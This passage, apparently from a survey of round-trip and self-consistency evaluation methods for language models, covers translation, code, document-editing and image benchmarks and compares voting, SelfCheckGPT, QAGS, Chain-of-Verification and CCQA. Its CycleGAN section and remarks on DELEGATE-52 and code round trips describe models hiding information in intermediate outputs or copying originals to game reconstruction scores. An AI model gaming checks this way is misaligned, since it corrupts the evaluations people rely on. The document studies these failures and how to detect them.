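Much of this comes from how the systems handled sentences they couldn't analyse. They translated these word by word, and most of the words then translated back into themselves. An English sentence about a Russian court case came back as a jumble beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us". About two thirds of the original words were still there, so its BLEU score was 0.59.

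Somers also compared three hard texts with three easy ones (a children's story, some weather forecasts and a tourist phrase book). The forward scores were clearly higher for the easy texts, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six, so a web designer could not have used them to tell whether a page would translate well.

Somers ended by doubting the result, and the doubt turned out to be justified. BLEU and the F-score reward the right words even when the sentence makes no sense, so human raters might have found a closer link between the two directions.

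In *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, Moon, Cho and Park (2020) compared sentences by meaning instead, using numerical representations from a language model. In their example, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". This round trip ranked 1,947th out of 1,997 under BLEU, but near the middle under two measures of meaning.

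They also used the same back-translator for all 22 English-to-German systems in their main comparison, so differences in score had to come from the forward translation. With Microsoft's translator as the back-translator, the correlation with human ratings was 0.85 for BLEU and about 0.95 for both measures of meaning. With a poorly trained back-translator, it fell to 0.51 for BLEU but only to 0.91 for the better measure of meaning.

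Even BLEU did far better here than it had for Somers, so the new measures can't fully explain the improvement. The shared back-translator and better translation systems probably helped too. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that modern neural systems don't simply copy words across, as the older ones did. But the improvement varied by language. For translation from English into eight languages, the better measure had an average correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, but only 0.26 for Chinese.

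### A near-perfect correlation across six models

*Lost in Translation* (Skorobogat and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that tests current language models with round trips. Its 1,600 samples come from sending 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages and back to English. One chain runs through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and another through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. A judge model compares the final English with the original and deducts points for each error, from 1 for awkward phrasing to 25 for a complete loss of meaning. The score is the share of texts that keep at least 80 points.

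The judge reads only English, so it doesn't need to know Quechua. As with the explanation loop, the judge doesn't need to be stronger than the model under test.

The main result is a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings from LMArena, a website where users compare models' replies. It covers only six model variants, made up of three models with and without reasoning. A correlation of 0.94 here means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Of the 720 ways to order six models, six agree at least this well, which gives the reported p-value of 0.008. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but three closely matched models are a small basis for claims about models in general.

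The correlation with LMArena also comes from a simpler test than the benchmark itself. The researchers translated the texts into a single language and back, for seven widely spoken languages such as French and Korean. The user ratings therefore can't confirm the benchmark's most striking result, which is about much smaller languages. Gemini 3 Flash passed 97% of texts on the chains of well-resourced languages and 59% on the two chains with the least-resourced ones, where the next best model passed 32%. These results are believable, but they depend on the judge.

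To address Somers's objections, the researchers wrote 60 difficult sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and misleading grammar, and sent them through the same eight chains. Models ranked in much the same order as on the main benchmark, which shows that the ranking doesn't depend on easy texts. The test could still miss a bad translation that comes back intact, as in the "tit for tat" example, because the judge compared only the first and last versions.

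*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) shows that the old problem can return in a new form. Its test set, based on farm machinery manuals, contained 5,332 translated passages in 24 languages, each with one planted error, such as "should" in place of "must" or 300 hours in place of 30. A small language model translated each passage back into English, and a program checked whether the error was still visible.

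Before extra training, 94% of the weakened obligations stayed visible. After Oksanen trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, only 30% did. In one Estonian passage, used oil "should" be collected, but the trained model turned this back into "must" because it had learned the usual wording of English manuals. Its translation quality scores rose at the same time.

Changed numbers were still visible after the round trip in 97% of cases before training and 93% after. This is probably because a model can guess that a safety instruction contains "must", but can't easily guess whether a service interval is 30 hours or 300. A successful round trip is therefore better evidence when the details are hard to guess.

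Oksanen also trained the same small model to read the English and the translation side by side and report differences. This checker caught 90% of the planted errors, compared with 67% for the trained back-translator, excluding one error type that the program couldn't score reliably. But on real translations, only one of 20 Finnish passages that it flagged contained a real difference. The whole study used one manufacturer's manuals and a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

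### Code

Code suits round trips better than prose does, because a program can test whether two pieces of code behave alike. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, used this as follows:

1. A model sees a few lines of code in their file and describes them in at most 128 characters.
2. A script deletes the lines and puts the description in their place as a to-do comment.
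3. The same model writes new code from the comment.
4. The project's own unit tests, which are small programs that check for correct behaviour, run on the result.

The model writes three descriptions of each code snippet, then writes one new version of the code from each description. Round-trip correctness is the share of these versions that pass the tests. A new version can look different from the original and still count if it passes.

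A model might also pass without a useful description, since the surrounding file can make the missing lines obvious. The researchers therefore repeated the third step with the comment "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the result:

forward lift = (pass rate with the model's description) − (pass rate with the empty comment)

These are some of the results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The last column is the round-trip score minus the forward lift.

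| Model | Standard HumanEval score | Round trip | With the empty comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% |

PaLM 2-S did no better with its own descriptions than with none. DeepSeekCoder passed 40.2% of the time with its descriptions and 9.8% without them, so most of its success depended on the descriptions. Without the test that omits descriptions, an experimenter could easily conclude that PaLM 2-S's descriptions had helped.

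Across seven models, the correlation between round-trip correctness and the standard score was 0.96, and it was the same on ARCADE, a set of data science problems. The models ranged from very weak to fairly strong for their time, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but round-trip correctness also ranked three versions of PaLM 2 with the same number of parameters in the right order. All of these models are now far out of date, so the numbers are mainly useful as evidence about the method.

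The round trip let the researchers test models on ordinary software that nobody had turned into a benchmark. They sampled 5,961 snippets from 58 open-source projects and found that scores varied widely between projects. They kept a snippet only if deleting it changed the test results, because otherwise a model could have passed by writing nothing. This ruled out about 40% of the candidates.

A model could exploit this method by repeating the code instead of describing it, then copying it back for a perfect score. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely in ordinary models but warn that it could easily happen if someone trained a model to raise the score.

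*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, January 2026) is a stricter successor that asks models to work through compression algorithms without running any code. The simplest algorithm, run-length encoding, replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and a count, so "aaab" becomes (a, 3), (b, 1). The model has to predict the compressed version of a string, or recover the string from the compressed version. In some tasks it sees only the code for the opposite direction and has to work out the inverse.

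Every string has exactly one correct compressed version, so the researchers can check that version as well as the string recovered from it. They couldn't do this with descriptions of code, because many different descriptions would be acceptable. The 15 models had up to 33 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and none was reliable, even on run-length encoding. Extra training on worked examples and asking a model to revise its answer each helped only modestly.

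Maveli and colleagues found that models often pass the forward and backward tasks but fail the round trip, and conclude that the models' internal representations contradict each other. Ordinary errors could explain at least some of these failures. If a model gets 80% of strings right in each direction, it gets both directions right on between 60% and 80% of them, depending on how much the errors overlap. Showing a real contradiction would require finding strings on which a model reliably gets each step right separately but still fails the round trip.

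*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) chains several round trips together in both translation and code. In one example, a model rewrites a multiplication as repeated addition and then changes it back. A program runs the first and last versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. With three pairs of instructions and three rounds, one starting point leads to 27 final versions. For translation, the scores correlated above 0.7 with the 2024 results of WMT, an annual translation competition, even though the method used none of the competition's reference translations.

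### Documents

Chaining matters even more in DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Laban, Schnabel and Neville published in April 2026 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers and recipes to crystallography files and sheet music. Each editing task comes with a second task that undoes it. For example, a model might have to split a charity's ledger into one file per expense category, then, in a fresh session, merge the files back in date order.

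Merging the files correctly should restore the original ledger, so nobody has to write out what the split version should look like. The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each kind of document. The one for recipes accepts 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g but penalises 800 g heavily. They also tried GPT-5.4 as a general-purpose judge. On the harder cases, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores, partly because it gave high marks to documents that looked similar but contained serious errors. *Lost in Translation* relies on a similar judge, so its results should be treated with some caution, although comparing two paragraphs is easier than comparing two ledgers.

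Each of 19 models did ten round trips in a row, for a total of 20 edits. The last column shows where a model would have ended up if every trip had lost the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Constant loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
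| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

Losses slowed over time. One likely reason is that most documents had fewer than ten pairs of tasks, so later trips repeated earlier ones, and a model that has handled an edit once will probably handle it again. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first trip but 16 points apart after the tenth, so a single round trip can be a poor predictor of performance over a long series.

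The averages give a misleading picture of individual documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 80.9, but in about 62% of its runs, no round trip lost 10 points or more. The other 38% had at least one such drop, and these drops accounted for 86% of all the points the model lost. Someone who checked only a few of its edits could easily have missed the one that badly damaged a file.

Laban and colleagues warn that their method can't measure a single edit on its own. A low score could come from a bad split or a bad merge. A high score doesn't prove that the split was good, because a model that leaves the ledger untouched both times gets a perfect score. To check for this, they had another model review 12,409 edits. In 94% of cases, the tested model had attempted at least part of the task, but in 17% it had attempted only part. A partly completed edit is usually easier to undo, so the scores are probably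 a little too high.

They also assume that the second edit rarely repairs an error from the first, since two random errors are unlikely to cancel. Oksanen's back-translator is a counterexample, because its repairs weren't random. The assumption is more reliable for a ledger, where a model cannot guess a lost amount, than for a standard safety instruction.

The companies behind the top three models have all released newer ones, so the scores describe the models available in early 2026. Models were already improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished with a score of 14.7, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, finished with 71.5.

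The researchers also tried a small version with pictures, using nine image-editing models. The best scored 63 after one round trip, and none scored above about 30 after ten.

### Images

Some of the best evidence about the middle of a round trip comes from CycleGAN, a 2017 system that learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps. It learns from a set of photographs and a set of maps, which don't have to be matched in pairs. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two more networks push the outputs to look like real maps and photographs.

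That alone wouldn't make the map match the photograph, since F could draw a convincing map of somewhere else. CycleGAN therefore also trains F and G to reduce a cycle-consistency loss. For a photograph x and a map y,

loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where ‖ ‖ measures how different two pictures are. The loss is zero if every photograph and every map survives its round trip unchanged. The hope was that F would have to draw the right streets and buildings, because G would need them to rebuild the photograph.

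Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the rebuilt photographs matched the originals too closely. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the map, yet every dot reappeared in the rebuilt photograph. A real street map doesn't record such details, and thousands of different photographs could fit the same map, so G must have been getting the information from somewhere else.

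Boosting the map's contrast revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked blank. F had learned to encode details of the photograph in this pattern, and G had learned to decode them. Changing the map by about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, spoiled the reconstruction. Saving the map as an ordinary JPEG, which discards fine detail, also spoiled it. Smoother, broader changes had little effect, which suggests that most of the information about the photograph was in the hidden pattern rather than in the visible map.

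In another experiment, the researchers could make G produce whatever aerial photograph they wanted by adding a faint pattern to almost any map. The altered map looked the same as before. A perfect return therefore didn't prove that the map in the middle meaningfully represented the place in the photograph.

F learned to hide information without being designed to, because training rewarded reconstructing the original perfectly and the hidden pattern was an effective way to do that. Laban and colleagues see a similar danger in using their editing tasks for training, since a model could learn to leave documents unchanged or to keep a copy of the original in the edited file.

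### What carries over to the explanation loop

The explanation loop protects against copying better than any of these tests. A back-translator can reuse a word that was never translated, and G can read a hidden pattern, because both receive the intermediate output. A closed-book answerer receives only the questions and their options, which are short enough for a person to read.

The control that Allamanis and colleagues used for code also works in the loop. Asking the questions with and without the explanation in view shows how much the explanation contributes. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the open-book answerer matched the key on 88 and the closed-book answerer on 74, a difference of 14 points. A large difference is a good result for code, where it means that the description was informative, but in the loop it shows a weakness in the answerer, which couldn't supply the same facts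 from memory.

A small difference may just mean that the questions are easy. We can test this by having the weaker model from the difficulty check answer them with and without the explanation. If its score rises from 50% to 80% with the explanation, the questions depend on information that the explanation provides. If it rises only from 75% to 80%, most of the questions needed no explanation.

Altering the intermediate output can also show whether the return trip depends on a hidden signal. Saving the map as a JPEG left it looking the same to a person but ruined the return, which exposed the signal. In the loop, rewording both the questions and the options could serve as a similar test, especially if a different model does the rewording. If full-loop accuracy then falls sharply although a person confirms that the meaning hasn't changed, some of the matches depended on familiar wording.

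The high correlations reported for translation (0.94) and code (0.96) don't carry over to the loop of explaining, questioning and answering. They come from tests that compare the result with a known original or run it through existing unit tests. The loop compares two outputs of a model, and its only published correlation with an outside benchmark is 0.361. An error in the middle also does more harm in the loop, because a false claim in an explanation goes into the answer key and there is no correct original to check it against. In the translation example, the English phrase "tit for tat" was still available for comparison after it had been turned into nonsense.

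Starting from a trusted text, as SPICE does, would solve that problem, but the test would then measure whether the model knows what is in the document rather than whether its answers agree with its own explanations.

A translation round trip also tests the whole text, while the loop tests only the parts covered by the questions. Suppose an explanation makes 40 claims, one of them false, and the question writer picks five at random to test. The chance of picking the false one is only one in eight. Serious errors in DELEGATE-52 were rare and concentrated, and if errors in explanations are similar, five questions per topic will miss most of them.

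An experimenter also can't chain this loop to see whether small errors build up, because it ends in a list of answer letters, which can't be the starting point for another trip. A translated text or an edited ledger can go straight into the next trip because it's the same kind of thing as the original.

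## Choosing between the loop, repeated sampling and question-based fact checks

Several other methods look for errors by comparing one output of a model with another, or with a document. They are easy to confuse with the explanation loop because they use similar parts, but they differ in what stays fixed, what changes, and what a disagreement means.

In the loop, the model explains a fact and then answers a question about it, so a disagreement can come from the explanation, the question or the answer. In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question several times and only its random choices change, so disagreement means that it is unsure. In a question-based check of a summary, a model answers the same question once from the summary and once from its source. Disagreement then usually means that the summary contains something the source doesn't.

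Novikova and colleagues distinguish tests that vary the input from tests that draw several outputs from one input. The loop combines the two, since the answerer gets a new prompt and its output is sampled again.

### Taking a vote over repeated answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency decoding. A model reasons its way through a question several times, and a program ignores the reasoning and picks the most common final answer. With m samples, that is the answer a with the largest value of

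Σ 1[aᵢ = a], summed over i = 1 to m

The idea is that different lines of correct reasoning end at the same answer, while mistakes tend to scatter.

Suppose high tides come 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, and one arrives at 6:00 on Monday morning. A model is asked five times when Tuesday morning's high tide is, and it answers 6:50, 6:25, 6:50, 6:50 and 5:10. A majority vote picks 6:50, which is correct, and discards the two arithmetic errors. Now suppose the model is asked five times where the name "spring tide" comes from, and it answers "the season" four times and "to leap up" once. The vote picks "the season", which is false, with 80% agreement, although the correct answer about Tuesday's tide had only 60%.

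More samples won't help with the second question, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If a model is right 60% of the time and only one wrong answer is possible, a majority vote over five independent samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 41 is right about 90%. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same votes are right 32% and 10% of the time.

Repeated sampling originally produced large gains. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Strong models now have less room to improve on tests like that. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on mathematics problems with 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on general questions with 20 samples, which is one question out of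 250. Loo had another model choose the most consistent answer, whereas the original method counts votes.

On hard questions, voting has more room to improve accuracy, but the majority answer is also wrong more often. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for a small Qwen model and 65.7% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3% respectively, because the gains on the questions that improved were larger than the losses on the others. Voting over very few samples may not help. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote over three samples lowered accuracy on GPQA by 2.5 points at roughly triple the cost.

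People also use the level of agreement as a sign of confidence, which is closer to what a round-trip score does. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the answer they agreed on was wrong 48% of the time. Some of this agreement came from a preference for certain option positions. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that shuffling the options in the GPT-4.1 study cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

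*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that high-agreement answers were right 42% to 83% of the time, 1.2 to 3.6 times the usual rate. Agreement is therefore useful for deciding what to check first, but this accuracy is far too low for accepting answers unchecked.

Models that reason before answering are more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 65% to 77% for the smaller model on GPQA Diamond. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Across eight models, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on a mathematics test, whether or not the models reasoned first. Giving confident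 answers more weight didn't beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test, after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Comparing a passage with further samples

A vote needs short answers that a program can count, so it can't be used on a page about the tides. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extended the idea to whole passages. It samples 20 more passages from the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with them. In the version that worked best, a model judges one sample at a time, deciding whether it supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the share of samples that don't support it, so a high score suggests that the sentence may be wrong.

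If a model invents a date and gives a different one each time, the sentence scores close to 1. But if a model falsely says that the spring tide is named after the season, and 15 of the 20 new passages repeat the claim, the sentence scores only 0.25 and looks fairly safe.

Another version looks much more like the explanation loop. A model writes multiple-choice questions from the original passage, and an answerer answers them with each new sample in view. This open-book method tests whether two explanations agree, while the closed-book loop tests whether the model can supply the fact when given only the question.

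Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, written by GPT-3. Annotators found that 73% of the sentences were at least partly false. The method's scores for the passages correlated with human ratings at 0.78 for the best version and 0.61 for the version with questions. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the best version's correlation to 0.86 but didn't improve the version with questions.

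The best version also takes a lot of computation. It needs 20 samples and 160 judgments for a passage of eight sentences. Using only four samples reduced the correlation just slightly, to 0.76, so most people could cut the computation by four fifths.

SelfCheckGPT is now mainly a baseline for newer detectors, as in *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) and *OpenHalDet* (2026). The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) reports that a later method, MetaQA, outperforms it. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes it as well suited to detecting arbitrary inventions but unable to detect errors that a model makes consistently, which remains its main weakness. The problem extends beyond methods that compare samples, as Tan and colleagues found that all four types of detector they tried had trouble with these self-consistent errors. Adding a second model helped.

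### Checking a summary against its source

Question-based checks of summaries avoid this weakness because they compare the summary with a text that the model under test didn't write. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced one such check, QAGS. One model writes questions from a summary, and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source article. A program then compares the two answers by the words they share.

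In their example, a summary of a rugby report says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. Asked "Who scored their first try of the season?", the answerer gives "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. Because a summary is supposed to follow its source, the error is in the summary, provided that the answerer read the article correctly.

In the explanation loop, no text is treated as correct, so a mismatch doesn't show which side to reject, and a shared error causes no mismatch. Lin and colleagues give an extreme example of a coherent but false picture, in which every country is at the North Pole and covers exactly one square metre. A model that answered consistently with this picture could get a perfect score in the loop, but a summary containing the same claims would fail a check against an atlas.

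The source document makes it possible to test faithfulness, though not truth. A summary that accurately repeats an article's mistake passes.

QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments on one set of news summaries, compared with 0.30 for the best alternative. On a second set, with shorter and more freely worded summaries, the correlation was only 0.17. Many of the errors came from the model that answered the questions. In a sample of 400 questions from the second set, it gave a wrong answer from the article 32.5% of the time. In another 8%, the answers from the article and the summary were both right, but the program missed their similarity because they used different words. Current models answer questions about articles far more accurately, but an experimenter should still look at some mismatches before concluding that the summary is wrong.

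QAGS can't detect omissions, because every question comes from the summary. The explanation loop has the same limitation. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) adds questions written from the source and gives more weight to those that a good summary would probably answer. On a set of news summaries that people had rated for four qualities, including consistency and relevance, the average correlation with the ratings was 0.34 for QuestEval and 0.14 for QAGS. For consistency alone, QuestEval's correlation was higher when it used only questions written from the summary (0.47) than when it used both kinds (0.42).

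In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tuned each component of a question-based method and beat earlier ones by 14% on average. They found that question quality and recognising questions that a text can't answer both mattered a lot.

Researchers still use question-based fact checks. *QFS-Composer* (2026), for example, applies QAGS and QuestEval to summaries in less-resourced languages. But with stronger models, it's often simpler to skip generating questions. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) has a model judge each sentence of a summary directly against the document. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a model score the summary on a fixed list of questions about faithfulness. Summaries of long documents are harder to check. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested six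 automatic measures and found them less reliable on dense claims that draw on large parts of the source.

### Questioning a draft without showing it

Chain-of-Verification is the method most like the explanation loop, except that it uses the mismatches to improve the text. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a draft, writes questions that check the draft's claims, answers the questions and then revises the draft.

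In one example, the model lists politicians born in New York and includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, so the revised list leaves her out.

If the draft is in view while the model answers, it tends to repeat what is already there, and the check is worth little. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions using Llama 65B, an early open model:

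| Version | Correct names in lists | Supported facts in biographies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft only | 17% | 55.9% |
| Answers written with the draft in view | 29% | 60.8% |
| All questions answered together, without the draft | 36% | Not tested |
| Each question answered alone, without the draft | 32% | 63.7% |
| Each question answered alone, then an explicit comparison with the draft | Not tested | 71.4% |

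Hiding the draft helped in both tasks, but in the biographies, explicitly comparing the answers with the draft helped more. A model can answer a question correctly and still fail to detect that the answer contradicts its draft.

A question can also repeat the draft's claim, as in "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. This is consistent with the tendency to answer yes that affected several of the shorter loops.

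Most of the improvement came from deleting claims. The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, which works out to a drop from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 supported facts and from 7.3 to 3.5 unsupported ones. In the lists, the best version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones. This trade-off makes more sense when reliability matters more than completeness.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that the model got only about 17% of the names in its lists right, but about 70% of the individual questions. The comparison is a little unfair, because naming a politician from a particular city is harder than recalling where a given politician was born, but it still shows why separate questions can expose errors in a draft.

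Chain-of-Verification can't correct a false claim if the model repeats it when asked directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers without outside data, and combines the method with a search for relevant documents.

### Regenerating the question

CCQA, published in September 2025, applies cycle consistency to votes without a clear winner. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *CCQA*, sampled five solutions to each problem. If at least three agreed, the majority answer stood. Otherwise, a separate small model wrote a question from each solution, and a program compared it with the original:

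similarity = 0.4 × word overlap + 0.6 × similarity of meaning

The solution with the highest similarity won.

In one of their examples, Marco and his dad pick 30 pounds of strawberries together. His dad's weigh 11 pounds, and the problem is to find the weight of Marco's. If a solution adds the numbers and gets 41, the regenerated question will probably be about a total, so its similarity to the original will be low. But if a solution subtracts and gets 18 instead of 19, the regenerated question may well match the original perfectly. The method should therefore be better at catching misread problems than arithmetic mistakes.

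Kim and Yoon tested eight small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics and common-sense questions. CCQA beat plain voting in 36 of the 48 combinations of model and question set, tied in seven and lost in five. The average gain was 0.9 points, and the largest was 5.0, for Llama 3.2 3B on a set of arithmetic problems.

The gain is small partly because the regenerated question plays a role only when the vote is unclear. On GSM8K this happened for 36% of problems. The majority answer was right on 19% of those, and CCQA's choice on 22%. (The paper prints the same voting figures for another test, SVAMP, which is probably a copying error.)

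The largest reported accuracy gain on unclear votes was on StrategyQA, whose questions have yes-or-no answers. Accuracy there rose from 37% to 48%, which is still no better than guessing. Five yes-or-no answers always produce a majority, so some replies in these cases must have been neither yes nor no.

Kim and Yoon acknowledge that the method depends on a good question writer and that they tested it only in English. The method also can't help when the model repeats the same error three times out of five. There is no evidence yet that it would help large models, whose votes are unclear less often.

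### Which method to use

The costs below are for one explanation, summary or question. The loop and Chain-of-Verification have five questions each.

| Method | Input | Comparison | Errors caught | Errors missed | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation loop | A topic | Closed-book answers with the answer key | Claims the model contradicts in a new session | Shared errors, untested claims | Low: 11 calls |
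| Self-consistency decoding | A question with a short answer | Several answers to it | Occasional slips | Errors that win the vote | Medium: 5 to 40 answers |
| SelfCheckGPT | A passage | Each sentence with new samples | Claims that vary between samples | Claims most samples repeat | High: 20 passages, 160 judgments |
| QAGS, QuestEval | A summary and its source | Answers from each text | Unsupported claims; omissions (QuestEval only) | Errors in the source | Medium: 40 short answers for QAGS |
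| Chain-of-Verification | A request for a text | The draft with separate answers | Claims the model contradicts when asked directly | Errors it repeats | Low: 13 calls |
| CCQA | A question with a short answer | Regenerated questions with the original | Misread problems | Errors that win the vote, some arithmetic slips | Low: 5 answers, sometimes 5 short questions |

The loop is a good way to compare models if they all answer questions from a common pool and a person has checked the answer keys. Agreement between samples is a poor substitute. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than a smaller model's did on GPQA, but GPT-4.1's majority answers were slightly less accurate.

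To check a single explanation, a user can treat it as a summary and a trusted reference text as its source. Writing questions from both, as in QuestEval, lets the check cover omissions as well as false claims. If no reference text exists, asking separate open questions in the style of Chain-of-Verification can at least show which claims to look up.

A good way to filter training data is to sample several answers to each question and keep only the examples where a large majority of the answers agree. Someone should check a random sample of the kept examples against ground truth before training, because the errors that pass this filter are the ones the model makes most consistently.
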